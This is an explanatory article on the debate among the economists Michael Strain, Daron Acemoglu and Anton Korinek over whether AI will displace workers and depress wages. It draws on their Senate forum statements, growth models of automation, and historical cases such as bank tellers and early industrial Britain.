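# Michael R. Strain and the economists who warn that AI will displace workers

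## What the economists claim, and whether they have debated directly

Michael R. Strain is an American labor economist who argues that generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, will disrupt many jobs but raise productivity and incomes without causing a lasting rise in unemployment. He directs economic policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington, and made this argument in "The Case for AI Optimism", a 2024 essay in the journal National Affairs. According to his Aspen Economic Strategy Group biography, he also writes for the Financial Times and sat on the National Academies committee that produced the report "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work".

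Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek are both more pessimistic than Strain, but for different reasons. Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for work on institutions and prosperity, studies automation by breaking jobs into tasks and asking which of them machines take over. He worries that companies will use AI to replace workers for little gain in productivity, which economists call so-so automation. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, studies what much more capable AI systems would do to the economy. He thinks wages could collapse once machines can do the same work as people cheaply.

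Displacement, technological unemployment and pay are separate issues in the debate over whether AI "takes jobs". Displacement is the loss of particular tasks or jobs to machines, whether or not the workers find other work. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness, caused by advances in technology, among people who want to work. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, but according to Strain the tellers moved on to customer service and harder problems, which would make this displacement without technological unemployment. People can also keep working but earn less, and average pay can rise while some group's pay falls.

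### The Senate forum of November 1, 2023

The closest Strain has come to a direct exchange with Acemoglu and Korinek was at a closed forum on the workforce on the morning of November 1, 2023. It was the third in a series of "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted that autumn to inform legislation. Axios listed fifteen speakers, including the three economists, company executives and five union representatives. The forum lasted two hours, which would have given each speaker eight minutes if the time was split evenly.

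All three economists put their views in writing. Strain (2023) told the senators that generative AI "will not affect unemployment". Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, warned that AI on its current path would increase inequality and limit wage growth. Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, asked the Senate to plan for scenarios including ones in which AI can automate most work within 5 to 20 years.

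| Statement | Displacement | Lasting unemployment | Wages | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain, November 2023 | Yes, some occupations will shrink | No | Household incomes rise overall | At least the next several decades |
| Acemoglu, November 2023 | Yes, on the current path | No forecast | Slower growth, more inequality | No date given |
| Korinek, November 2023 | Yes, in every scenario | A risk if AI matches human abilities | A large fall in that case | 5 to 20 years |

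Strain argues that technology increases demand for workers. It lets them produce more per hour, so firms compete harder for them and wages rise. People then spend more, and businesses need more staff. His evidence is that the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone and better factory robots all arrived in the United States over the last five decades with no upward trend in the unemployment rate. He plainly expects displacement, but he denies that it will become harder for people who want work to find it. Middle-wage occupations made up roughly a third of American jobs in 1970 and about a quarter by the middle of the 2010s, and he attributes most of that decline to computing and robotics. At one point in his statement, he defines technological unemployment as "job loss due to technological advances", which is really a description of displacement.

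His forecast is more limited than its flat wording suggests. Two weeks after the forum, AEI's *Work in a World of Abundance* (2023) gave his horizon as at least the next several decades, so he was not ruling out a jobless economy forever. He is also less optimistic about wages than the title of his essay suggests. In National Review's *Don’t Slow the Clock*, he complained that economists are often too quick to dismiss disruption. He noted that many historians believe living standards of the British working class did not improve for decades after the Industrial Revolution began, and that pay fell steeply in some of the occupations that survived. His promise of higher incomes therefore applies to typical households over a long period, and offers little to someone who loses a good clerical job at fifty.

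Acemoglu's comments focus on pay and do not forecast the unemployment rate. He estimates that automation explains about 50 to 70 percent of the increase in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States, and he notes that the real earnings of men with a high-school education or less have fallen since 1980. He expects AI to continue the pattern. In the late 2010s, workplaces whose tasks AI could automate were among the first to adopt it, and they also cut back on hiring.

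Acemoglu qualifies his warning that AI will hurt workers with the words "on this path," and quoting him without them omits an important condition. His pessimism is about the direction of technology, meaning whether innovation aims to replace workers or help them do more. He thinks generative AI is unusually well suited to making workers more capable. For example, an electrician could diagnose a rare fault with a tool that draws on records of similar cases.

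Acemoglu and Strain contradict each other less than their billing as opponents suggests. Full employment is compatible with poor wage growth for a large part of the workforce, which is roughly how Acemoglu describes the United States since 1980. They interpret those decades very differently, though. Strain emphasizes that the share of households earning between $35,000 and $100,000, adjusted for inflation, shrank mostly because households moved above the upper limit, while Acemoglu emphasizes the falling earnings of less-educated men. Both descriptions can be accurate because household income and individual earnings are different measures. Their real disagreement is about how AI will affect pay.

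Korinek offered scenarios instead of a single forecast. In what he called the historical scenario, AI automates a range of tasks, creates new opportunities for the affected workers and raises productivity, as the steam engine and electricity did. In his "baseline" scenario, AI reaches human level at all work tasks in 20 years. In the aggressive one, machines can do all cognitive work within 5 years, and office workers lose out before manual workers because robotics has to catch up. He gave each scenario a probability of at least 10 percent and said he was highly uncertain.

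Korinek uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for AI that matches all human cognitive abilities. Transformative AI is a broader term for AI that can do most or all of the work people are now paid for. He argued that if transformative AI arrives and is cheaper than people, the wages of cognitive workers would tend to fall to the cost of running the machines, and capable robots would lower everyone else's wages too. Some demand for human workers would probably remain, because consumers may prefer a human for certain services, such as lawmaking, and because society may keep some jobs for humans on ethical grounds or to control AI systems better, but Korinek doubted that this would be enough to keep wages at their current level.

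Korinek's three minimum probabilities add up to 30 percent. He does not assign the other 70 percent in the statement, though calling the 20-year scenario the baseline suggests he gives it more weight. Since the historical scenario is very close to Strain's forecast, Korinek gave Strain's future at least a 10 percent chance. He objects to planning for that future alone. The deadline for the aggressive scenario is November 2028.

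One passage in Korinek's statement reads like an answer to Strain, although it names nobody. Korinek wrote that skeptical economists observe that the economy has always created new jobs when machines took over old ones. Strain makes this observation in his own statement, citing an estimate by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues that 60 percent of the jobs people held in 2018 had not been invented in 1940. Korinek countered that all new jobs are "recombinations of existing human abilities", so a machine that had acquired all those abilities would be as good at the new jobs as at the old. That seems right if machines do acquire them all. Strain did not address that possibility in his statement, saying only that we do not know how the technology will evolve. So in their statements they were answering different questions, Strain about machines that can do some of what people do and Korinek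 about machines that can do all of it.

It is much harder to establish what the speakers said to each other in the room. The most detailed account comes from one of them, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate AI Insight*, which Atkinson published later, lists claims he heard and rejected. According to the list, people argued that automation lowers wages, that technology has caused inequality, that unemployment could reach Great Depression levels, and that AGI could arrive in five years. Others said that the tax code favors capital over workers and that AI should complement workers instead of eliminating jobs.

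Some of these match the written statements. Acemoglu's comments include the points about taxes and about complementing workers, and Korinek's include the five-year date. But Atkinson named no speakers, so a union official could have made any of these points. The comparison with the Great Depression appears in none of the three economists' papers. Atkinson also took a side himself. He had told Axios beforehand that he would argue against major employment effects, and his reply to the fear of mass joblessness is essentially Strain's, that productivity lowers costs, people buy more, and firms hire.

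The host's summary is weak evidence of what any one speaker thought. Schumer said in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) that "we can all agree" that AI poses a real and pressing risk to the workforce, but Strain had just submitted a paper whose first point was that fears of technological unemployment are overblown. Strain may have objected, or he may have taken "risk" to mean disruption, which he does expect. Without a public transcript, nobody outside the room can know how he responded, or whether anyone pressed him on AGI or Korinek on his probabilities. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reported that the event drew mostly staffers because senators had votes on a spending package.

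### Replies by name

Outside that forum, a limited search found no debate between Strain and either critic, and no reply in which either side names the other. Such exchanges may still exist, since Strain regularly speaks to business and nonprofit audiences whose meetings leave little record.

His public remarks support the same conclusion, at least where they are available in full. In *Generative AI's Disruption* (Strain 2024), a September 2024 interview about the National Affairs essay, Strain disputed Elon Musk's prediction that no job will be needed. He credited Autor's research twice but mentioned neither Acemoglu nor Korinek. It is hard for one side to claim Autor as an authority, because he also co-wrote the memo about "pro-worker AI" that Acemoglu, his co-author, cited at the forum. Strain repeated that AI is unlikely to drive up unemployment, but he conceded that its effect on the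 distribution of jobs, the subject on which Autor made his name, was "an open and important question". That concession is closer to Acemoglu's position than anything in Strain's Senate statement.

When Strain does pick opponents, they are usually the general public and the technology industry. In his May 2024 Project Syndicate column, *What the AI Pessimists Are Missing* (2024), he responded to opinion polls in which Americans described themselves as cautious or concerned about AI. No column by him on the subject from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced in Project Syndicate or the Financial Times, which matters because AI changed a great deal in those years. His view appeared most recently in *The End of Work?* (2026), a February 2026 piece in Faster, Please!, where his AEI colleague James Pethokoukis quoted him without saying when he had written the words. Strain reasoned that "AI won't take all our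 jobs" if people have a deep desire to contribute and if business leaders want and are able to make productive use of the talents of two-thirds of American adults.

This addresses only half of Korinek's scenario. Korinek also expects some human jobs to survive, but he worries about what they would pay. The desire to contribute is not evidence that those jobs would pay well. If anything, a strong desire to work would make people accept lower wages.

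### The two critics disagree with each other

Acemoglu and Korinek talked in public on April 25, 2024, when Korinek moderated a webinar at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, with Acemoglu as one of three panelists. In the transcript, Brookings' *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the tone is friendly throughout, and Korinek called Acemoglu's research on AI and labor markets a particularly important inspiration. As moderator, Korinek mostly asked questions, so readers have to infer the disagreement from the questions he chose and the answers he got.

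Korinek estimated that AI tools had made him 15 or 20 percent more productive. Acemoglu joked that he would give him 5, because Korinek was already very productive. He added that people who gained even that much were a small minority and not the low-paid workers he worried about. Acemoglu expected no "massive effects" in the next two years, and thought slow change would be partly good because it leaves time to adapt.

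Korinek then raised a claim he said he often heard, that AI would transform scientific discovery and innovation. "I wouldn't bank on it," Acemoglu said. He saw zero probability that AI at its current level could make a scientific breakthrough. That was in early 2024, and later systems have made the judgment outdated. His other argument, that more invention does not automatically make an economy more productive, has held up better. He said the United States granted or recorded about five times as many patents as in 1980, yet total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, was growing as slowly as at any time in the twentieth century.

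Acemoglu agreed in principle with the scenario planning that Korinek had urged on the Senate, but with a condition. Technology leaders would have to state their predictions openly and commit to accepting regulation, new competitors and possibly a wealth tax if those predictions failed. He also said there was far more uncertainty than experts admit, and that their confidence often fits their ideology and "their pocketbooks".

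The economists differ most over whether AGI should be a goal. Acemoglu told the panel that shared prosperity requires society to "abandon the obsession" with AGI. Korinek closed the event by imagining a future where machines do most of the necessary work and his grandchildren need not labor as earlier generations had to. "What a gift that would be," he said, provided the gains reach everyone. He had called work a means to an end in his Senate statement. Strain, the optimist, and Acemoglu, one of the pessimists, are on the other side from Korinek on this point. Strain wrote "Work is good" in his own statement, and Acemoglu wants AI that gives people better work to do.

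### Where they stand in 2026

Acemoglu has become blunter about predictions of total automation. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (June 2026) reported his reaction to fashionable talk about AI, including the idea that it will automate every job: "People are saying such stupid things." Acemoglu called about 80 percent of the discussion "brainless," then clarified that he meant speculative or close to fictional. He expects AI to add only roughly 0.55 percent to total factor productivity over the next decade. He also expects only about 5 percent of tasks to be profitably automated in the near term, worth 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP.

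He rejects the extreme forecast but still considers displacement a problem. "What we should be talking about is the displacement and unequalizing roles of AI," he told Lichtenberg. He granted that automation could produce very large productivity gains, but said this would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. He also said, without predicting it, that if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find jobs, history suggests there would be revolutions. On a New York Times panel, according to MIT News, he similarly called the idea of AI agents doing much of the work under human supervision "very unrealistic" and said that if it were realistic it would be "a horrible thing".

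Acemoglu's figures weaken Korinek's argument, but they also weaken Strain's optimism, at least about incomes. Strain argues that higher productivity raises wages, which in turn raises demand. If AI adds only half a percent to productivity in ten years, it would do little to raise wages or demand, and displaced workers would have to rely on something else to create jobs for them.

Strain kept to both parts of his view over the summer. In July he signed a statement by economists on AI, and Axios quoted him as saying that steering the technology "must be a first priority". In August he told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence that AI had been widely adopted beyond coding, and that customer service employment had barely moved. He also described his relationship with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects much larger productivity gains, as a model for how to disagree.

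In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper published in April for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) places the two critics in different camps. Korinek is among "the alarmed", who expect AI to substitute for a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade, and Acemoglu is among "the patient", who expect change over several decades. A third group, "the excited", believes AI will create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates, which is almost exactly how Strain puts his own position. Korinek fits his label a little loosely, because his statement that labor may become "optional for the economy", which Tawil quotes, applies only if the quest for AGI succeeds, and in 2023 he still gave the historical scenario a real chance.

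Korinek argued publicly with fellow economists, though not with Strain, in June 2026, when The Wall Street Journal interviewed him alongside Autor and the economist Martha Gimbel. In its headline, preserved in MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026), the Journal said the three would "square off".

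## What economic theory says about automation and wages

Strain (2023) based the forecast he gave the senators on the argument that higher output per hour makes firms compete for workers, which raises wages and leads to more spending and hiring. Better and more varied products also increase spending. In a Project Syndicate column later that month, *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off* (2023), he gave slow population growth as another reason to expect firms to compete for staff. The Congressional Budget Office forecast that the US population would grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next three decades, about a third of its pace from 1983 to 2022. Strain's main concern for those three decades was a shortage of workers.

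The weakest step in Strain's argument is the one from output per hour to wages. Output per hour is an average, but a competitive market pays workers their marginal product, the extra output a firm gets from one more worker. Trammell and Korinek (2023) start from this rule in their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The two measures usually rise together, but automation can raise the average without raising the marginal product. Suppose ten people make 100 chairs a day, and the owner buys machines that let five people make the same 100. Output per worker has doubled, but the owner has no use for a sixth worker, and five people need new jobs. Strain's argument holds here only if cheaper chairs sell in larger numbers, or if someone spends the savings on other things that people make.

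Acemoglu expects many uses of AI to raise output per hour only slightly, which would leave little extra income to spend on hiring. Korinek expects enormous gains in output but doubts that they will raise wages, because firms have no reason to compete for people when they can rent machines that do the same work. The link between productivity and pay had weakened even before generative AI. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) points out that pay for typical American workers has grown more slowly than productivity since 1979.

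### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, developed a model that separates these effects. In the model, firms assign each production task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When machines take over a task, displacement lowers the demand for labor. The productivity effect raises it, because lower costs leave people with more to spend, partly on work that still needs humans. New tasks, in which people have an advantage over machines, also raise the demand for labor.

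By definition, the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. If automation raises output per worker by 2 percent but cuts the labor share from 60 to 58 percent, the average wage falls by about 1.4 percent even though the economy has grown.

Strain relies on the same forces as Acemoglu but disagrees about their size. In his 2024 interview, Strain argued that people underrate new tasks because it is much easier to see which jobs a machine could take than to imagine jobs that do not exist yet. That is a good explanation of why past fears were exaggerated, but it is not a basis for estimating how many new tasks AI will create.

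Acemoglu worries most about so-so automation, where the productivity effect is weak. Self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus are the usual examples. According to Bloomberg Law's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), he fears such automation more than AI that takes everyone's job, because AI that powerful would at least make the economy far more productive.

When machines replace workers, cheaper machines leave more money to employ those workers elsewhere. Suppose a firm replaces 100 workers, each earning $20 an hour, with machines that do the same work. If the machine replacing each worker costs $19 an hour, the firm saves $100 an hour in total, enough to pay 5 workers elsewhere at the same wage. If it costs $5, the firm saves $1,500, enough to pay 75.

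This arithmetic leaves out the people who build and repair the machines. If half of what the firm spends on machines went to wages at $20 an hour, the expensive machines would support about 47 more jobs and the cheap ones about 12, which narrows the gap without closing it. The example also assumes that all the savings are spent on human labor, and that 100 people looking for work do not push the wage below $20. On the other hand, a firm with lower costs can cut its prices, sell more and hire staff for the tasks its machines cannot do. But the savings alone could pay for all 100 workers only if the machines were free, so the remaining jobs have to come from growth in sales, machine-building and new tasks.

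### Acemoglu's estimate of the gains

Acemoglu estimated AI's productivity gains in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He started from estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of the economy. Experiments with early AI tools suggested labor savings of just under 30 percent on such tasks. Because labor is about half of costs, he reduced this to a total cost saving of a little under 15 percent. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6 percent share gave an increase in total factor productivity of at most about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

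The main objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that it omits several channels he described. He left out the gains from improving machines at tasks they already do, which always raise wages in his own model. He also left out new tasks, partly because some could be harmful, such as manipulative advertising, and faster scientific progress, because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. His inputs are also dated, since they came from studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he applied them to a whole decade. The result is best read as a historical estimate of what the AI of 2023 could do for productivity. Acemoglu has not raised it since, and in June 2026 he gave a slightly lower figure of about 0.55 percent.

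### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens if AI keeps improving. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine would need. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes far more than adding up a spreadsheet. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computing improves. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

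Because of that last assumption, automation raises wages at first. While machines can do only some tasks, human work is the bottleneck and earns a premium. But each advance spreads the machines over more tasks and crowds the workers into fewer. The premium disappears once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, measured in units that do equal work. That share is one half if the economy has as much capital as labor, and ten elevenths if it has ten times as much. In one illustration of the second case, total wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85 percent, even though some tasks still require people.

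Automation can also raise wages by encouraging investment. It makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, which makes human labor scarce again relative to capital. If machines can eventually do every human task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose for illustration, capital grows by 18 percent a year in the long run, and wages collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year. If the share shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still rise, but more slowly as automation speeds up.

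| Scenario in Korinek and Suh | Assumption about tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

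In this model, "collapse" means that wages fall until a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital, which is more than zero. If the general level of technology stays constant, workers would earn the same amount in an economy with no automated tasks. Full automation would therefore erase what machines had added to wages, but would not push wages any lower.

New tasks do not keep wages from falling in this model because it assumes, as Korinek told the Senate, that new jobs recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, consists of defining a goal, drafting a request, reading the output and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before. Korinek and Suh also point out that the human brain has finite computing power, which suggests an upper limit on the complexity of human tasks. Both arguments are persuasive about what machines could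 eventually do, but they don't establish when.

The forecast also depends on what else the model includes. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource such as minerals, with a 10 percent share of the economy, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual. When they let machines automate research, technology improved so quickly that wages rose rapidly even after a collapse. They expect both forces to matter but did not combine them in one model. In another version, where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns ever more while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital.

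### Why a cheap machine caps the wage

The cap on wages does not depend on the details of this model. Suppose a machine can do an hour of someone's work equally well for $1. An employer who pays a person $20 an hour saves $19 by switching. If the worker offers to accept less, the machine is still cheaper until the wage falls to about $1. Moving to another occupation does not help if machines can do that work for $1 too.

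The argument holds only if customers do not care who does the work and employers can rent as many machines as they want at $1. If machines are scarce, firms will bid up the rent, and the wage can stay well above the cost of running a machine. A $1 wage would also buy more than it does today. If machines made everything twenty times more cheaply, $1 would buy what $20 buys now. Land would be an exception, since machines cannot make more of it so easily.

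### Models in which total wages do not fall

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds on scarcity of this kind. In his model, AGI can do all work, but computing power is finite at any moment, though it keeps growing. An hour of human work saves the computing power a machine would need to do it, and the worker earns the value of that saving. Restrepo uses "bottleneck" for work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy. Machines eventually do some or all of this work. Other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may still be done only by people, but their pay has the same limit, because firms would automate the work if it cost more.

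He then shows that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people did before, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already employs workers where they add most to output, so the move cannot raise output. The group must therefore already earn at least their old wages outside the zone.

Labor's share of income still falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10^54. Ten billion people would then supply about one part in 10^26 of all computing power, and almost all income would go to the computers' owners.

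Restrepo's model is closer to Korinek and Suh's than his result suggests. He compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh also find that full automation leaves wages no lower than in an economy without automation, and the collapse in their model is a fall from the much higher wages that partial automation had made possible. In *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same point about his baseline and consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" for an economy that begins, like today's, partly automated.

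Restrepo's guarantee has other limits. It covers total wages, so some workers can lose heavily, and in his model people's pay drops suddenly if better algorithms automate the last task their skills were good for. The argument also assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land or energy too, workers in the zone without AGI would have to outbid the machines' owners for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it did not, wages and the returns to land together would still rise, though workers who own no land might not share in that gain.

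Other economists expect wages to hold up because they think full automation will take a long time or never arrive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that many physical tasks are much harder for machines than abstract ones. It changes Restrepo's assumptions so that physical work needs far more computing power, and people then keep essential jobs and a positive share of income for a long time. They keep both forever only if automating the work is impossible or computing power stops growing. Thompson and colleagues think this growth might stop, or at least slow down. Annual improvement in processor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. They also cite a 2024 analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation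 halved every year.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be needed, because someone has to decide what AI agents should do, check the results and accept liability for them. This is plausible for systems that make mistakes people can catch. But it drops Restrepo's premise that AI could do all work, since such an AI could do the checking too.

### Jobs without good wages

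Strain's answer to full automation, which Pethokoukis quoted in Faster, Please!, was that people want to contribute and that employers will find uses for them. The principle of comparative advantage lends support to the second claim. Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or 10 lessons in an hour, and a person can produce one of either. The machine is better at both jobs, but it could produce ten designs in the time it takes to give one lesson, while the person could produce only one, so it makes sense to employ the person as a teacher.

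If the machine rents for $10 an hour, each of its lessons costs $1, so the teacher, who gives one lesson an hour, can earn at most $1 an hour. An hour's work would then buy ten designs instead of one, but it would cover little of the rent on an apartment. Strain's prediction that everyone who wants a job will find one is therefore compatible with Korinek's prediction that wages will collapse.

If wages fell low enough, though, unemployment would rise. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so most American employers could not legally offer the teacher $1. Other people would stop looking for work because the pay was not worth their time, and official statistics would not count them as unemployed. Growth models cover little of this. Trammell and Korinek mostly assume every worker has a job, and they warn that the assumption may fail if wages fall a long way.

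Strain wrote in his Project Syndicate column that he found his work fulfilling but went to it each day mainly to provide for his family. Even for him, then, the desire to contribute was not the main reason to work. He also wrote there that Elon Musk's jobless future might have so much of everything that inequality as we know it would disappear, or might be more unequal than the present if a few people owned the machines.

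A better argument for good wages is that customers will pay extra for human company and skill. Pethokoukis made it in the same piece, citing live music and personal trainers. Korinek and Suh also allow for it, finding that wages can keep growing under full automation if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest. The cap on wages would not apply to work whose value depends on a person doing it, like professional sport. But demand for such work would have to be very large. If the labor share fell from 60 to 10 percent, the economy would have to grow to six times its size just to keep total wages where they were. That is possible at the growth rates Korinek and Suh simulate, but would take a very long time at the rates Acemoglu expects.

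Strain has come close to accepting that pay could be a problem even if there are enough jobs. In a column on the value of work, Strain (2024) wrote that if machines became extremely capable, earnings subsidies might have to increase substantially and reach workers much higher up the wage scale. Those workers would need a subsidy only if employers no longer paid them enough to make working worthwhile.

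## What history shows, and whether policy can steer technology

Strain prefers recent American history to the Industrial Revolution as a guide to AI because he thinks contemporary examples will persuade more people. In his Senate statement, *AI Insights Forum* (2023), he relied on the facts that unemployment has not trended upward, a large share of jobs have been invented since 1940, middle-wage occupations have shrunk and household incomes have risen.

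The unemployment record is good evidence against the idea that a big wave of automation must leave people without work, but much weaker evidence about how displaced workers fared. The official rate counts a laid-off machinist as employed even if his new job pays half as much, and it leaves out anyone who has stopped looking. Telephone operators are an example of what the rate can miss. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women when AT&T brought in mechanical switches. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, draws on research by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* to describe the effects. Operators who lost their jobs were less likely to be working years later, and those who found work tended to earn less. Many never recovered, although the economy adjusted and later cohorts of young women found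 other jobs without a significant fall in wages.

The machines of the past fifty years also had narrow abilities, so their record cannot settle Korinek's question about machines that can do nearly everything.

The estimate that 60 percent of the jobs held in 2018 were new since 1940 comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which assembled eight decades of new job titles and linked them to census records and patents. A new specialty within an old trade can count as new work, so the figure does not mean that most Americans work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. If new work replaced old at a steady rate over those 78 years, it took over about 1.2 percent of jobs a year, or 11 percent in a decade. In Korinek's aggressive scenario, machines learn all cognitive work within 5 years, and at the historical pace only about 6 percent of jobs would be new by then.

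The kind of new work has changed too. In an earlier draft of the study, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) found that new work appeared mainly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations in the first four decades after the Second World War. Since 1980 it has appeared mainly in high-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

That shift fits Strain's third fact, the shrinking middle. Manufacturing fell from around a third of American jobs at the end of the war to a fifth in 1980 and less than a tenth today, according to passages of his National Affairs essay reproduced in *Americans have largely benefited from the past five decades of breathtaking advances* (2024). He blames technology far more than trade for the decline. He also sees a "new middle" growing in place of the old one, including heating mechanics, massage therapists, computer-support specialists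 and paralegals.

The list is mixed news for anyone choosing a career now, because language models cannot repair a furnace but can do much of what paralegals and support staff do. Strain suggested in 2024 that AI might take over legal research briefs and paperwork, leaving lawyers more time for strategy and witnesses. In the same interview, he explained that earlier computers eliminated many jobs in the middle of the labor market because they were good at following a series of steps exactly. Generative AI is not limited to fixed steps, so the old pattern is a poor guide to which jobs it will affect.

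Rising household incomes show that computing did not stop most American families from getting richer. But a household can cross Strain's $100,000 line without anyone getting a raise. His chart would count a shift from one earner making $70,000 in 1970 to two earners making $55,000 each today, in constant dollars, as upward mobility, even though each paycheck is smaller. The chart also does not separate the effect of technology from everything else that changed.

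### The bank tellers

Strain's best-known example, bank tellers, is much less convincing than it once was. In the September 2024 interview, host Michael Klein cited Strain's essay and said there were more tellers than before cash machines, "some very large number more." Strain agreed and called tellers "illuminating."

| Year | US bank tellers |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 |
| 2002 | 526,750 |
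| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2011 | 544,150 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

The 1970 figure comes from *Automated Teller Machine*, published by the University of Michigan's Ford School. The others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, the May 2007 and May 2011 editions of that survey, and the current handbook page, *Tellers*. The handbook uses a slightly different series from the surveys, but that cannot account for a fall of about 44 percent since 2007. Klein's claim was true only in comparison with the 1970s, when the economy had about half as many jobs. If the BLS projection is right, it won't be true even in that comparison by 2035.

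The first half of the story is still true. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed more tellers in total. Then customers began depositing checks by phone and stopped visiting branches. The BLS attributes the decline in branches to technological change, and expects video kiosks and more capable cash machines to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch. The financial crisis probably contributed to the drop between 2007 and 2011, before most people banked by phone.

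Bank of America repeated the teller story and the 60 percent figure in an April 2026 report. In *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, Lichtenberg (2026) contrasted the report with the essayist David Oks's argument that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" displaces workers. The cash machine took over one of the teller's tasks, while the phone removed the reason to go to the bank. One occupation cannot prove a general rule, but this one no longer supports the lesson Strain drew from it. It shows that employment can grow for decades alongside one technology and then fall quickly because of another.

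### What happened to workers in early industrial Britain

Acemoglu makes his main historical case in *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book with his MIT colleague Simon Johnson. They attack what they call the "productivity bandwagon," the belief that better technology inevitably raises wages. In *Rebalancing AI* (2023), they argue that better technology raises wages only when it makes an extra worker more valuable to employers, often by creating new tasks.

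Economists who warn that AI will displace workers cite Britain as a cautionary example. In *Written Testimony*, Acemoglu (2023) told a Senate committee that British workers fared terribly during the first century of industrialization. Their real pay barely rose, their hours grew longer and their life expectancy fell. He credits the improvement after 1850 partly to a change in technology, which began to give workers more to do, and partly to politics. More men gained the vote, unions became legal, and Parliament abolished laws that had made it hard to quit a job.

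Strain accepts much of this. In National Review, he had already criticized economists for dismissing disruption too quickly. In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, March 2026), he wrote that average wages stagnated or fell in at least the last two decades of the eighteenth century, and that some economists think typical workers waited several more decades for improvement. He believes the United States handled the computer age better because by then it had a safety net and wider access to education. Both men think institutions mattered, but only Acemoglu includes unions and the choice of technology.

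Other writers dispute this history. ITIF rejected the story of a half-century wait in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025). In *Book review*, a critique of *Power and Progress*, the economics blogger Noah Smith cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's estimate that real wages rose by about 12 percent and output per worker by about 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. Profits took a growing share of income, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

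If Crafts is right, wages would have grown by only 0.3 percent a year even if they had fully kept pace with productivity. Workers gained little on average mainly because productivity grew slowly, though hand weavers could still have been ruined. This makes Britain weaker evidence that automation diverts income from labor. But it does little to support Strain's optimism if Acemoglu is right that AI will add only about half a percent to productivity over ten years. If productivity grows as fast as Strain hopes, Britain is a poor comparison.

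Smith also points out that wages soared in China while its garment workers used descendants of the same British machines, which is a fair objection to blaming the loom alone. But a poor country importing mature machinery to make clothes for export is in a different position from one whose own weavers are losing their trade.

### How much automation changed American wages

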